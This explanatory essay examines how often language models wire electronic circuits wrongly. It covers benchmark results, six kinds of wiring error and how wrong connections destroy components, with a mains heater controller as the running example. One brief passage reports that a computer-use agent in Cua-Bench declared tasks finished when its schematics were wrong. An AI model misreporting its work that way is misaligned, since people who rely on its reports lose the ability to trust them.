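# Safety risks of circuits designed by language models

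## From a written request to a powered circuit

Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can design electronic circuits. A user describes a device in a few sentences, and the model replies with a parts list and wiring instructions or, with the right software, the files a factory needs to make the circuit board. Mistakes are more serious here than in programming because a wrong connection can cause permanent damage as soon as someone turns on the power, whereas a programmer can usually correct a wrong line of code and run it again. If the circuit handles mains electricity, a mistake can also damage the building and injure people in it.

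Language models have only recently become able to turn a written request into a working circuit. Jansen (2023), in *From Words to Wires*, had GPT-4 and an early Claude design 25 small devices, then used GPT-4 to draft six more unusual ones, most of which needed corrections from an expert before they worked as intended. Anthropic's *Claude can design electronic prototypes from start to finish* (2026) reported that Claude had designed a speakerphone, a voice-assistant hub and a handheld virtual pet, and that the prototypes needed no fixes to their circuitry. The models Anthropic had tried a little over a year earlier could not reliably lay out a circuit board. Three devices that a company chose to test its own model don't show how often such designs fail, but they do show that a model can now go from idea to prototype. Jansen warned of fire, electric shock and ruined equipment and advised non-experts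 not to build such devices, but better models will presumably tempt more of them to try.

### Electrical and design terms

Suppose someone wants a heater controller, a small computer that reads a temperature sensor and turns on a 1 kW mains heater through a relay when the room is cold. A relay is an electromagnetic switch. Current through its coil pulls two metal contacts together, and the contacts carry the heater's current. This relay's coil runs on 5 volts and draws 500 milliamps.

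Voltage, in volts (V), is the electrical push between two points. Current, in amperes (A), is the rate at which charge flows, and resistance, in ohms (Ω), is how strongly a part opposes that flow. By Ohm's law, voltage = current × resistance, so the coil has a resistance of 5 V ÷ 0.5 A = 10 Ω. Power, in watts (W), is voltage × current, so the coil takes 5 V × 0.5 A = 2.5 W, nearly all of which becomes heat. Across 12 V, the same coil would pass 1.2 A and take 14.4 W, almost six times the heat for 2.4 times the voltage. This is why parts that last for years at the right voltage can fail quickly at a higher one.

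A circuit design begins as a schematic, a diagram of the circuit's parts and how their pins connect. A pin is one electrical terminal of a part, and the pinout lists what each pin does. Connected pins form a net, and the full list of nets is the netlist. The netlist is the schematic in text form, so a language model can write it directly. A net that delivers power at a fixed voltage, such as 5 V, is a supply rail.

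Whether a connection is right depends on the part's datasheet, a document from the manufacturer that can run to hundreds of pages. It gives the pinout, the limits and usually a recommended circuit. *DRCY* (Dumont, Herbert and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a 3.3 V signal driving an input meant for 1.8 V, which may damage the part or make it malfunction without any visible sign.

Datasheets list two kinds of limit, which beginners often confuse. The manufacturer guarantees that the part works within the recommended operating range. The absolute maximum rating is the voltage, current or temperature beyond which the part may be permanently damaged. The TMP36, a common temperature sensor, works from 2.7 to 5.5 V and has an absolute maximum supply voltage of 7 V. At 6 V it should survive, but the manufacturer doesn't guarantee a correct reading.

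A wrong connection is a link the parts cannot tolerate, a missing link, or a link that depends on a part that is missing or has the wrong value. The last kind is easy to overlook because every wire on the diagram may go to a sensible place even when a necessary resistor is missing.

### The heater controller, correctly wired

The computer is an Arduino Uno, a cheap board for learners built around a microcontroller, a small programmable chip that reads sensors and switches other parts. The relay coil's 500 milliamp current comes from a task in Jansen's benchmark, in which a Uno must turn a relay on for two seconds and off for five. The task gives no coil voltage and attaches nothing to the relay, so the 5 V, the sensor and the heater are additions. Half an ampere is a lot for a hobby relay (common 5 V types draw less than 100 mA), and most of the circuit's support parts are needed because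 of it.

The coil needs 500 mA, but an output pin on the classic Uno should supply no more than about 20 mA, and its absolute maximum is 40 mA. The pin therefore controls a transistor, an electronic switch that carries the coil's current. A suitable type is a logic-level MOSFET, which turns fully on when its control terminal, the gate, is at 5 V. The coil also needs its own 5 V supply, rated for at least 1 A, because the fuse on the Uno's USB socket allows only about 500 mA for the whole board.

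| Net | Pins it joins |
|---|---|
| Uno 5 V rail | Uno 5V pin; sensor supply pin; one end of a 100 nF capacitor |
| Temperature signal | sensor output; Uno analogue input A0 |
| Relay 5 V rail | positive terminal of the relay supply; coil, first end; diode, striped end |
| Switched coil | coil, second end; diode, plain end; MOSFET drain |
| Control | Uno output pin 8; one end of a 220 Ω resistor |
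| Gate | other end of the 220 Ω resistor; MOSFET gate; one end of a 10 kΩ resistor |
| Ground | Uno GND; sensor ground; other end of the capacitor; MOSFET source; other end of the 10 kΩ resistor; negative terminal of the relay supply |
| Mains live | incoming live wire; one end of the fuse |
| Fused live | other end of the fuse; relay common contact |
| Switched live | relay normally-open contact; one end of the thermal cut-out |
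| Heater live | other end of the thermal cut-out; heater, first terminal |
| Neutral | incoming neutral wire; heater, second terminal |
| Protective earth | incoming earth wire; metal case of the heater; metal enclosure, if there is one |

At 20 °C the sensor puts out 0.70 V. The program reads that voltage, determines that the room is too cold and sets pin 8 to 5 V. The MOSFET conducts, half an ampere flows through the coil, the contacts close and the heater comes on. When pin 8 returns to 0 V, the MOSFET stops conducting, and the diode provides a loop for the coil's current to flow through until it dies away. The 10 kΩ resistor holds the gate at 0 V while the Uno starts up, before the program controls the pin, so the heater stays off.

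On the mains side, a 1,000 W load draws 4.3 A at 230 V, or 8.3 A at North America's 120 V. The contacts, fuse holder and wires all need to be rated for mains voltage and for more than that current. The fuse should be the next standard size above the current. The thermal cut-out is a separate device that opens the circuit when it gets too hot, whatever the program is doing.

No net in the table has pins on both the mains side and the low-voltage side. This separation is called isolation, a barrier that keeps dangerous voltage from reaching anything a person can touch. Inside the relay, insulation separates the coil from the contacts, and only magnetic force passes between them. Both 5 V supplies need the same kind of barrier from the mains, which is a good reason to buy them ready-made with a safety certificate. The sensor and its wires also need insulation from the heater's live parts.

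### From request to power-up

Srinivasan, Turnbull and Pearce (2026), in *Surveying GenAI-based Automation in Printed Circuit Board Design and Test*, follow a board through its life and observe that a flaw missed at one stage raises costs at later ones. For a small project, the sums are modest. Svensson (2026), in *Eurorack wavetable polysynth designed by Claude Fable 5.2*, gives an unusually complete account of one such project, a synthesizer module that cost about $200. Claude designed the module, and Svensson, who had made a few boards before, put it together.

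The written request nearly always leaves something out. Jansen's relay task omits the coil voltage. A request for a heater controller might not mention the country, which determines the mains voltage, or that the heater has a metal case. The model can ask for the missing details or assume them. Svensson sent one paragraph, and the design developed through further exchanges. Correcting an error at this stage takes only a sentence.

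Next the model draws up the parts list, or bill of materials. This takes work because chips rarely function alone. According to Anthropic's *Making Claude a better electrical engineer* (2025), a typical chip may need up to a dozen supporting parts, and the documentation is often vague about how to wire them. A model can now also find where to buy the parts. Claude found all of Svensson's components, spread over four vendors. The person confirms that each part is on sale in the version the design assumes, and pays. Correcting a mistake after ordering means buying the part again and waiting for delivery, rather than editing one line of the list.

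Wrong connections enter the design at the netlist. Designers traditionally pick symbols for the parts, arrange them on a page and wire the pins. *SchGen* (2026) notes that this work remained largely manual while automation concentrated on the later stages. Language models can now automate it. *pcbGPT* (King, Kehrberg and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that turns a plain-language request into a schematic for KiCad, a free design program. The model searches KiCad's library for real parts instead of relying on memory. A second tool converts every datasheet page into an image, passes the images and text to a model in batches of up to 45 pages, and merges the results into a summary of each pin's function and the supporting parts the chip requires. The main model then writes the circuit as a short Python program. Software runs the program and checks its structure, another model judges whether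 the circuit fits the request, and the main model revises it until the design passes or the attempts run out.

The output is a draft that King and colleagues intend for people who can read a schematic. They state that the system is not reliable enough to replace expert review. An electrical rule check (ERC) can help at this stage by searching the schematic for structural faults such as unconnected pins, and a SPICE simulation can help by calculating voltages and currents over time from mathematical models of the parts. Human review, a check by someone competent in electronics before the circuit is built, is also best done at this stage, because all the connections are in one document and moving a wire takes seconds.

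Board layout turns the netlist into the geometry of a printed circuit board (PCB) by placing each part and routing the copper tracks that join them. OpenAI showed its GPT-6 Astra model doing this in KiCad from a given schematic. *Can AI Now Design PCBs That Just Work?* (Posch, 2026) points out that layout is one step among many, and that a board normally goes through several independent engineers and stringent tests before mass production. A layout also reproduces any errors in the netlist. If the netlist sends 12 V to a 5 V part, even a perfect layout will too, and a design rule check (DRC) won't catch the error, because it only looks for physical faults such as tracks too close together. The person checks what the screen doesn't show, such as whether the parts fit and, on the heater controller, whether the gap between mains and low-voltage copper is wide enough. A fix at this stage may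 mean rerouting part of the board, but still doesn't require buying anything.

The next step is to pay for components and boards. Svensson measured the components when they arrived, found that the board needed a small revision, and only then uploaded the files to a manufacturer. Five boards, the minimum order, arrived about a week later. Revising the design after ordering would have meant paying for another batch and waiting another week. Dumont and colleagues say that remaking a faulty board costs tens of thousands of dollars and causes weeks to months of delay. They work for a company that sells design-review software, which gives them a reason to stress the expense, but they are describing commercial products with hundreds of components, for which the figure is believable.

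In small projects, people still do most of the assembly. Claude wrote Svensson a step-by-step soldering guide, and Svensson did the soldering. Some of this is starting to change. Impromptu, a student project at Rutgers, aims to automate assembly along with design and verification. Srinivasan and colleagues describe how factories inspect finished boards with cameras and X-rays. These inspections catch bad solder joints and misplaced parts, but a board that matches a wrong schematic would pass. Once a board is assembled, correcting a connection means unsoldering parts, cutting tracks and adding wires by hand.

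When a person connects the power supply, any error still in the circuit takes physical effect. Svensson loaded the software Claude had written and switched on the module, which worked. The only damage had come earlier, when Svensson tested the board with a multimeter on the wrong setting and blew a resistor. That was a human error and cheap to repair. A comparable accident on the low-voltage half of the heater controller might destroy a sensor or the Uno. On the mains half, it might kill the person doing the work.

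### A chatbot at the breadboard, an agent in the design software

Not everyone passes through all these stages. Many hobbyists use a breadboard, a plastic block with rows of spring contacts that hold wires and parts, so they don't have to solder or wait for an order. *Designing and assembling my first PCB* (2026) describes how a programmer with little hardware experience began this way. The programmer got lights blinking on an Arduino with help from language models, then connected a small display and a sensor on a breadboard. For their first printed circuit board, the programmer copied the connection diagram from the sensor's datasheet into KiCad by hand.

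When a hobbyist builds a circuit on a breadboard, the chatbot only gives advice. It may describe the circuit in a paragraph or a list of wires, which the hobbyist then connects. Often there is no netlist for software to check or a second person to read, and perhaps a minute passes between connecting the last wire and turning on the power. The hobbyist handles every wire, so they have a chance to ask about one that looks wrong, if they know enough to notice it. Breadboards are also unfit for mains voltage, so only the low-voltage half of the heater controller could safely go on one.

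An agent is a language model that operates software itself. mixelpixx's *Konnect*, a plugin for KiCad, gives a model 217 tools for drawing schematics, placing parts, routing tracks and preparing files for the factory. This work produces a schematic, and days pass before any hardware exists, both of which make checking easier. But the agent makes far more decisions before anyone looks. Claude spent about thirty minutes on Svensson's module, including its software, while simpler boards had taken Svensson several evenings. A person who did not choose the parts or draw the wires has to work out the reasons for them. *home hardware part one*, written by an engineer in the days after GPT-6 Astra came out, saw little point in producing a whole board from one prompt and valued the agent for reading datasheets and doing the chores of an electrical engineer's job. Someone who uploads the files produced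 from a single request may not study the circuit until it fails, whereas someone who uses the agent for those chores already knows the design by the time it is ready to order.

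## How often language models connect parts wrongly, and in what ways

Anyone who orders a board without studying the design relies on the model to have connected every part correctly. Published scores for language models' circuit designs range from less than 5% to 96%. Most of that spread comes from differences between the tests, so a score means little without details of the test behind it.

### Simple devices in 2023

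Jansen tested models that are now long out of date, but documented their individual errors in unusual detail. In one test, Jansen asked the models for the pinouts of 100 parts common in hobby tutorials, from two-pin resistors to 40-pin chips. GPT-4 got every pin right for 74 of them, compared with 55 for GPT-3.5 and 56 for Claude-v1, an early Claude model. When Jansen ignored mistakes on nonessential pins, GPT-4's score rose to 86.

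Even the strict score did not cover everything needed to wire a real circuit. Jansen checked pin names but not pin numbers, because manufacturers often sell the same part in several packages with the pins in a different order. A model could pass by listing a supply pin called VCC, but the person building the circuit would still have to find out which metal leg that is.

The other benchmark required designs for 25 complete devices, each with a parts list, pinouts, a netlist and a program. After its first attempt, each model received a list of 12 common errors and could revise its work until it found nothing more to fix. GPT-4 produced 24 correct schematics and Claude-v1 produced 15. Among the tasks Claude-v1 failed were the relay, on which the heater controller is based, the DC motor and the stepper motor. All three loads draw more current than a microcontroller pin can supply. Claude-v1's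 program for the relay was correct, so only the wiring would have stopped the device from working.

GPT-4 got a quarter of the pinouts wrong but still designed nearly every circuit, partly because the 25 devices needed only some of the 100 parts. Its answers also depended on how Jansen asked. It gave a wrong pinout for the MLX90614 temperature sensor when asked about the sensor alone, but a correct one as part of a full circuit. The devices were common in introductory courses, and Jansen acknowledges that the models had probably seen similar ones in training.

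To get away from the tutorials, Jansen based the six unusual devices on rare parts or strange combinations of common ones. GPT-4's basic designs for three of them essentially worked, though nearly all six needed corrections. The most worrying errors were in a random number generator that combined a radiation sensor with a nixie tube, a glass display from the 1950s that needs about 170 V. GPT-4 usually included a high-voltage supply for the tube, but when it got this wrong, it typically connected the tube to the 5 V from the USB socket.

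The radiation sensor also needs a pull-up resistor, which holds the signal line at the supply voltage until the sensor detects a particle and pulls the line low. After Jansen added a reminder about this resistor to the request, GPT-4 seemed to neglect the high-voltage supply. Over several versions of the request, it generally got either the sensor's circuit or the tube's circuit right, but not both.

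When a user asks a language model to fix one connection in a circuit, the model can break another that was correct. Newer models probably do this less often, but it is still worth comparing the whole netlist before and after each revision, not only the part that was supposed to change.

### Whole boards from datasheets

In March 2026, Qiu, Xiao and Pan introduced a much harder test, *HWE-Bench*. They collected 300 board designs from GitHub and OSHWLab, where people share hardware projects, and asked six models to design each board from a description of what it should do. More than half of the boards have between 51 and 100 pins, and 27 have over 150. Qiu and colleagues supplied the relevant datasheets as structured text, so the models didn't have to find or decipher them. Each model divided the circuit into modules, assigned parts to them, wrote a netlist for each module and merged the results.

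The researchers then graded the merged netlist in two ways. Static checks compared its connections with rules written for that board, such as which pins must be connected for two chips to communicate. In a SPICE simulation, the design passed if nothing exceeded its safe limits and the voltages at the test points fell within the expected ranges. The average pass rate was 71.84% for the static checks and 58.65% for the simulation. The share of boards that were right overall was much lower, at 8.15% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 6.58% for GPT-5.2, and between 4% and 5.2% for the other four models.

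Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed 77.73% of the static checks and 67.92% of the simulations. These percentages probably count individual checks rather than boards, which is how Qiu and colleagues seem to define their metric. If the percentages were of boards, at least 45% of its boards would have passed both, and the figures would not fit together. A board that faced ten independent checks, with a 77.73% chance of passing each, would pass all ten only about 8% of the time.

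The paper is also inconsistent about which test was harder. Its discussion says that most models scored higher in simulation than on the static checks, but its results tables show all six scoring lower. The tables match the averages, so the discussion is presumably wrong, but small differences between the models shouldn't carry much weight. A failed check also doesn't always mean a wrong connection. Qiu and colleagues point out that a circuit can have many valid designs, and a fixed rule may reject one that would have worked.

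Scores also varied with the kind of board. Industrial boards scored highest, averaging above 80% on both tests. Qiu and colleagues suggest that these boards use standard circuits for isolation and communication, which were common in the models' training data. Boards for internet-connected devices averaged 75.28% on the static checks but 45% in simulation, so many of them had the expected connections but the wrong voltages or currents.

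The models were very reliable with pins whose names describe one clear job, such as RST for reset or SDA for data. They made serious mistakes with multi-function pins, which can do several jobs but only one at a time. On an Arduino Uno, for example, pin A4 can read a voltage from a sensor or carry data to a display over I²C, a two-wire link between chips. A model asked to add a display to the heater controller might connect the display's data line to A4 and move the temperature sensor there too, even though the pin can handle only one of them at a time.

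Models also made mistakes with redundant pins. A chip may have several ground pins, and the designer needs to connect them all. Models sometimes connected only some of them or made up connections.

One of the boards that Qiu and colleagues examined closely, a soldering station, closely resembles the heater controller. It uses the same microcontroller chip as the Uno to control a 24 V heating element through a MOSFET. In the temperature-sensing module, the model confused the MOSFET's gate with a terminal of a different transistor. In the power module, it connected the same gate directly to a microcontroller pin, so the gate had conflicting purposes in the two modules. The conflict disappeared when the prompt required the model to trace the signal from the microcontroller to the heater before writing any connections.

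### Boards that look finished

A netlist still needs a physical layout before it can become a board. *EDA Bench* (2026), an anonymous conference submission, required agents to recreate 35 public designs as complete KiCad projects with the copper tracks in place. The designs ranged from small connector adapters to large boards that carry a computer module. The grading software extracted the copper from each layout, applied simulated signals to the board's external connectors and measured the response. Agents could design the inside of the board differently from the original.

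In the runs graded in May 2026, OpenAI's Codex agent, using GPT-5.5 at medium reasoning effort, produced projects that the grader could read for all 35 boards but scored 2.79%. At the highest effort setting, it produced only 21 readable projects but scored 4.58%, the highest of any agent. A project that opens in KiCad and looks like a circuit board is therefore very weak evidence that the circuit works.

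Control tests suggest that the grader worked and the low scores are real. All 35 original designs got full marks, and versions with deliberate structural faults got no more than 15%. But a short circuit, a swapped connector pin or a missing track limits the score for the whole board, however much of the rest is right. A score of 4.58% therefore doesn't mean that the agent got 95% of its connections wrong, and some of its boards may have had a good netlist and a bad layout.

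Tools made a large difference. Without web access, the GPT-5.5 agent produced no readable projects at the medium, high or highest effort settings. With web access, it still scored under 5%, even though the original designs were all public and it could in principle have found and adapted them.

Snorkel AI's *Cua-Bench* tested an agent that operated KiCad through the screen. It completed 4 of 25 schematic tasks, all of which involved changing a single component, and none of the 16 that required building a schematic from scratch. Most of the errors involved planning, reading the screen or navigating the program, so the result is weak evidence about the model's knowledge of electronics. Of the 21 failures, 16 occurred because the agent ran out of steps. In the other five, it declared the task finished when the schematic was wrong.

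### Results from newer models

The models in those board tests are several generations old. In September 2026, Posch reported that GPT-6 Astra had scored 69.3% on EEBench, a benchmark covering a range of hardware engineering work. Claude Opus 5 scored about the same but was slower and more expensive. The margin of error was 10 percentage points either way, too wide to tell which model was better. The developers of atopile, a system that lets agents design KiCad boards by writing code, run the benchmark. They know the work well but benefit if agents look capable. Even so, opinion of the models has improved a lot since 2024, when Hackaday, the site Posch writes for, concluded that people might as well design the whole board by hand.

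The most impressive result comes from Anthropic, which says its three prototypes worked without any fixes to their circuits, though the software or case may have needed changes. According to EconoTimes' *Diode Computers Builds Three Devices From Claude Fable 5.2 Designs* (2026), Diode Computers built all three. Diode is a Brooklyn circuit-board company that had already helped Anthropic train Claude to design circuits. Ur Rehman, writing for Diode, says the partnership aims to build the right tools and guardrails around a general-purpose model. Diode was therefore skilled enough to recognise a bad circuit, but it also had a stake in the outcome.

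The training was meant to fix mistakes seen in the partnership's earlier work. Diode's engineers need reference designs, each showing one chip with all the supporting parts it requires. Anthropic reported in December 2025 that Claude often missed datasheet details about how to configure a chip or misread pictures of example schematics, and that it also misused Diode's design language. The partners wrote a test for each chip that checked that the circuit met its requirements, without insisting on particular parts. A test might require at least 22 microfarads of capacitance between power and ground and accept any capacitors that provided it.

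Anthropic used this work in training Claude Sonnet 4.5. In blind comparisons, Diode's engineers preferred the new model's reference designs to Claude Sonnet 4's in 82% of cases. That is good evidence of improvement, but the better of two designs can still be wrong. Claude Sonnet 4.5 later came first in the test by Qiu and colleagues, yet it got more than nine boards in ten wrong.

Three working prototypes out of three are limited evidence of a high success rate. A model that succeeded with only 37% of such devices would still get three out of three about one time in twenty. At Claude Sonnet 4.5's success rate of 8.15%, this would happen in about one in 1,800 sets of three. Claude Fable 5.2 is either far better at this or worked under far easier conditions, and probably both.

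Svensson's synthesizer is a fourth success, and neither Anthropic nor Diode helped build it. But people are presumably more willing to write about projects that worked than ones that didn't. Svensson says the module isn't especially advanced, because a ready-made microcontroller board, the Daisy Seed3, performs most of its functions. Claude's circuit mainly had to bring power and control signals to that board and take the sound out. Buying the hardest part of a circuit ready-made is a sensible way to reduce the number of connections a model can get wrong.

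### Why the scores form no trend

| Source | Model | What it had to produce | What counted as success | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jansen, 2023 | GPT-4 | Schematic of a simple Arduino device | An expert judged that the wiring would do the job | 24 of 25 |
| Qiu and colleagues, March 2026 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Netlist for a whole board, with datasheets supplied | The board worked as a whole and passed both kinds of test | 8.15% |
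| *EDA Bench*, May 2026 | GPT-5.5 in Codex | Finished layout of a public design | Correct signals at the external connectors, with partial credit | 4.58% |
| Snorkel AI, June 2026 | A computer-use agent | New or edited schematic, made through the screen | Every requirement of the task met | 4 of 25 |
| Posch on EEBench, September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Various hardware engineering tasks | EEBench's own scoring | 69.3% |
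| Anthropic, November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | Complete device | Prototype worked with no circuit fixes | 3 of 3 |

The scores in the last column fall sharply between 2023 and the spring of 2026 and recover by the autumn because the tasks changed. GPT-4 had to wire a handful of parts to an Arduino, whereas GPT-5.5 had to lay out boards that professional engineers had designed. The scores also depend on the tools a model has, and the same model can go from 35 readable boards to none without access to the web.

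The most useful figure for someone planning a project comes from the most similar task. For a chatbot's advice on a simple Arduino circuit, that is Jansen's 24 out of 25, and current models are presumably at least as good. For a board with a hundred pins and several chips, the only large test is by Qiu and colleagues, and the models it tested are out of date. The best current models probably succeed much more than 8% of the time, but nobody has published a comparable test of them.

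These tests also mostly measure whether a circuit works, not whether it is safe. A heater controller with no fuse, thermal cut-out or earth wire could get full marks, because it would still switch the heater on when the room got cold. A nixie tube connected to 5 V would fail but do no harm, because it would just stay dark. The simulation by Qiu and colleagues rejects designs with excessive voltages or short circuits, and *EDA Bench* penalises shorts. But both combine these faults with harmless ones in a single score, so you can't tell from the score how many of the failed boards would have damaged anything.

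### How small errors compound

A model can connect nearly every pin correctly and still produce a faulty board. If each connection has probability *p* of being right and errors are independent, the probability that all *n* connections are right is *pⁿ*.

If a language model makes each connection on a 400-connection board with 99.9% accuracy, the chance of a faultless board is 0.999⁴⁰⁰, or about 67%. At 99% accuracy, the chance falls to 0.99⁴⁰⁰, or about 2%, and the average board has four errors. A 99% chance of a faultless board requires an error rate of no more than about one in 40,000 connections.

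Small circuits are much more likely to be wired correctly because they have fewer connections. The heater controller's wiring table lists 35 connections if the controller has a metal enclosure. At 99.9% accuracy per connection, about 97% of such circuits would have no wiring errors, and at 99% about 70% would have none. This is one reason a model can do well on hobby projects and badly on full boards, even if its information about the individual parts is equally good.

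Real errors aren't independent, because a model that misreads one pinout may get several connections to that part wrong. For a given accuracy per connection, this clustering means that more boards have no errors and the faulty ones have more errors each. Accuracy also varies from pin to pin, as the multi-function pins show, and an agent that checks its own work may remove some errors before anyone sees the design. The calculation therefore can't predict how often a particular model will fail.

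Checking only some of the connections gives little assurance that a design is correct. Suppose a design has 400 connections, each with a 99% chance of being right, and a reviewer checks 50 of them. There is about a 60% chance that all 50 are right, and the other 350 will contain three or four errors on average.

### Types of wrong connection

Most of the wiring errors in these tests fit into six types. The examples in the table come from Jansen's devices, except for the soldering station, which Qiu and colleagues describe.

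| Error | What the model does | Example | The same error in the heater controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong pinout | Gives a pin the wrong job | Incorrect pinout for the MLX90614 temperature sensor | Supply and ground swapped on the temperature sensor |
| Wrong voltage | Connects the right pin to a net at the wrong voltage | Nixie tube on 5 V instead of 170 V | 5 V relay coil on a 12 V supply |
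| Missing support part | Leaves out a part that another part needs, or gives it the wrong value | No high-voltage supply for the nixie tube | No diode across the relay coil |
| Pin used twice | Gives one pin two jobs that it can't do together | Conflicting connections to the MOSFET's gate in the soldering station | Sensor output and display data line both on A4 |
| Wrong part variant | Designs for a different version of the part | Pin numbers that the chosen microcontroller board didn't have | Ordinary MOSFET instead of a logic-level one |
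| Invented part | Specifies something that doesn't exist | Made-up software library for a light sensor | Relay with a part number that no manufacturer uses |

These types of error can overlap. If a pinout is wrong for the part in use but right for the same part in another package, the underlying error is that the model used the pinout of the wrong variant. Leaving one of a chip's ground pins unconnected is best counted as a wrong pinout, because the model has treated a necessary pin as optional.

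Nobody will notice a missing support part, such as the diode across a relay coil, unless they already know the circuit needs it or read about it in a datasheet. A wrong voltage can be just as hard to see if the netlist labels a rail "VCC" or "power" without giving its voltage.

The wrong variant of a part can end up in the finished circuit. The IRF540 and IRL540 are both MOSFETs with the same three pins in the same order, and their names differ by one letter, but only the IRL540 is a logic-level type. The IRF540 is specified for 10 V at the gate, so in the heater controller it might turn on only partly and overheat. It would still fit the board, and the connections in the netlist would be the same.

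Jansen also found that GPT-4 often chose discontinued parts, probably because they appear often in old tutorials, and that it was less competent with newer variants. When an invented or discontinued part can't be bought, the danger is that the buyer will accept a similar one from the shop without checking that it has the same pinout and voltage limits.

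## Wrong connections that destroy components

Once a circuit is powered, a wrong pinout or a missing diode can destroy a component by passing too much current through it, putting too much voltage across it or reversing the polarity of its supply. The faults below all occur on the low-voltage side of a circuit, where they mostly waste money and time.

### How parts fail

Too much current destroys parts by overheating them. The heat in a resistance is current² × resistance, so doubling the current quadruples the heat. A microscopic transistor inside a chip can overheat in milliseconds, while a voltage regulator the size of a fingernail may take a minute. The builder may notice a smell, a scorch mark or a part too hot to touch. Rugged Circuits' *10 Ways to Destroy An Arduino* points out that sometimes the only sign is an error message the next time the builder tries to load a program. Rugged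 Circuits sells boards with extra protection, so it has a reason to emphasize the danger, but anyone can check its calculations against the datasheets.

Too much voltage breaks down the insulation inside a chip. In a 5 V microcontroller, the layer that insulates each transistor's gate is roughly 10 nanometres thick and withstands about 1 volt per nanometre. Above that, it can puncture in well under a microsecond, with no smoke or smell. To prevent this, most chips have a small protection diode between each pin and the supply rail. The diode conducts when the pin's voltage rises about half a volt above the rail. It can absorb a static spark but burns out under a continuous overload.

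Reversed polarity usually destroys chips by heat as well. A correctly powered chip blocks current from its ground pin to its supply pin, but with the supply reversed it conducts almost like a plain wire. Reversing the power at an Uno's Vin pin can destroy both of its microcontrollers and its regulator, according to Rugged Circuits. Electrolytic capacitors, the small metal cans that smooth a supply, may take seconds or minutes to swell and burst when reversed.

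The heater controller's temperature sensor, a TMP36, is easy to reverse. Its datasheet draws the pins as seen from below, with the output in the middle. If a model treats the drawing as a view from above, it swaps supply and ground. The sensor then quickly gets hot enough to hurt a finger, though it may survive if someone disconnects it in time.

Whether components survive a wrong connection is partly luck. In *How to cook an ESP32 on your Jackpot (Don't do this)*, several people describe plugging a microcontroller module into a controller board the wrong way round. One found the controller board unharmed and revived the module by replacing a three-pin part, probably its regulator.

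Damage may also appear weeks later, so a circuit that works on its first day may still have a wrong connection. Microchip's *30 Electrical Characteristics*, a datasheet chapter for a chip in the same family as the Uno's, warns that long exposure to the absolute maximum ratings may affect reliability. Heavy current gradually thins the metal tracks inside a chip, and an overvoltage can leave insulation that leaks before it fails completely. In the forum thread *About the article "10 Ways to Destroy an Arduino"*, Gary asked whether the article's warnings were true, and another member replied that some of the faults take a while to do damage. The member added that people often short an output pin and get away with it, or end up with a pin that no longer switches fully on or off, as had happened on one of the member's own boards.

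### The relay coil

If a model wires the heater controller's coil directly between pin 8 and ground, the pin would have to supply the 500 mA the coil needs, which is 12.5 times the pin's absolute maximum current in Atmel's *ATMEGA328P-PU Datasheet* (2010).

The pin can't deliver half an ampere, because its internal resistance of about 25 Ω and the coil's 10 Ω limit the current to roughly 5 V ÷ 35 Ω = 143 mA. That is still more than three times the maximum, and it produces 0.143² × 25 = 0.5 W of heat in a very small area of silicon. The coil gets only 1.4 V, and a 5 V relay typically needs about 3.75 V to close. The builder sees a relay that does nothing and may well leave the power on while asking the chatbot what is wrong.

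The usual remedy is to drive the coil through a transistor, but the transistors usually recommended are too small for this coil. In *facts for beginners using a arduino*, be80be recommends a 2N3904 or 2N7000 for a relay, with a resistor and a diode, and suggests finding a better part above 200 mA. That is good advice for a hobby relay that draws 80 mA, but a model that copies the same circuit for this coil would overload the transistor instead of the pin.

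The correct driver uses the connections in the heater controller's wiring table, with a larger MOSFET such as the IRL540.

| Part | What it does | If it is missing or wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Separate 5 V supply, at least 1 A | Supplies the coil's 500 mA | The Uno resets, or its USB fuse cuts off the power |
| IRL540 MOSFET | Switches the coil current and turns only about 0.02 W into heat | A 2N7000 or 2N3904 exceeds its current limit |
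| 220 Ω resistor from pin 8 to the gate | Limits the brief current that charges the gate to 23 mA | The pin delivers a very short surge of up to 200 mA at each switch-on |
| 10 kΩ resistor from gate to ground | Keeps the MOSFET off until the program starts | The relay may close by itself |
| Diode across the coil, stripe towards +5 V | Carries the coil's current after switch-off | The voltage spikes or, if the diode is backwards, the supply is shorted whenever the MOSFET turns on |
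| Wire joining the two supplies' grounds | Gives the gate signal a return path | The relay switches unreliably or not at all |

Beginners tend to find the diode the hardest part to justify, since the relay clicks without it. *How to destroy an arduino board* (Zucconi, 2016) lists coils without a diode among five common ways to ruin an Arduino. A coil stores energy in its magnetic field, equal to ½ × inductance × current². Relay datasheets often omit the inductance, but 0.1 henry is plausible for a coil this size. At 0.5 amps, the coil then stores ½ × 0.1 × 0.5² = 0.0125 joules, about what a one-gram paper clip gains by falling from chest height.

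That is very little energy, but without the diode it has no safe path. The voltage across a coil equals its inductance times the rate at which the current changes, so stopping 0.5 A in a microsecond would take 0.1 × 0.5 ÷ 0.000001 = 50,000 V. The voltage never gets that high because the MOSFET, which has a limit of 100 V, breaks down first. At a little over 100 V it starts to conduct again and absorbs the coil's energy for about half a millisecond, initially at around 50 W.

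An IRL540 can withstand a pulse like that, so a controller without the diode may work on the bench and for a long time afterwards. A smaller transistor could fail at the first switch-off. The spike can also disturb the Uno through nearby wires and make it restart unexpectedly. With the diode, the voltage at the MOSFET stays below 6 V, and most of the current dies away within a few hundredths of a second. A suitable diode, such as the 1N4007, costs a few cents.

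### LEDs, logic levels, joined outputs and regulators

An LED has almost no resistance once it conducts, so it needs a resistor to limit the current. A red LED drops about 2 V. Connected directly to an Uno pin, it would pass roughly (5 − 2) ÷ 25 = 120 mA, six times what most small LEDs can take and three times the pin's maximum. With a 220 Ω resistor, the current falls to 12 mA. In *hardware hello world*, mcdow describes making this mistake, with no model involved, by connecting an LED directly to a 9 V battery. The LED did nothing at first because it was backwards, and on the second attempt it flashed brightly once and burned out. Claude then helped mcdow work out that the LED dropped 3 to 3.5 V and could take 20 mA. That requires a resistor of at least 300 Ω, and mcdow used 1,000 Ω.

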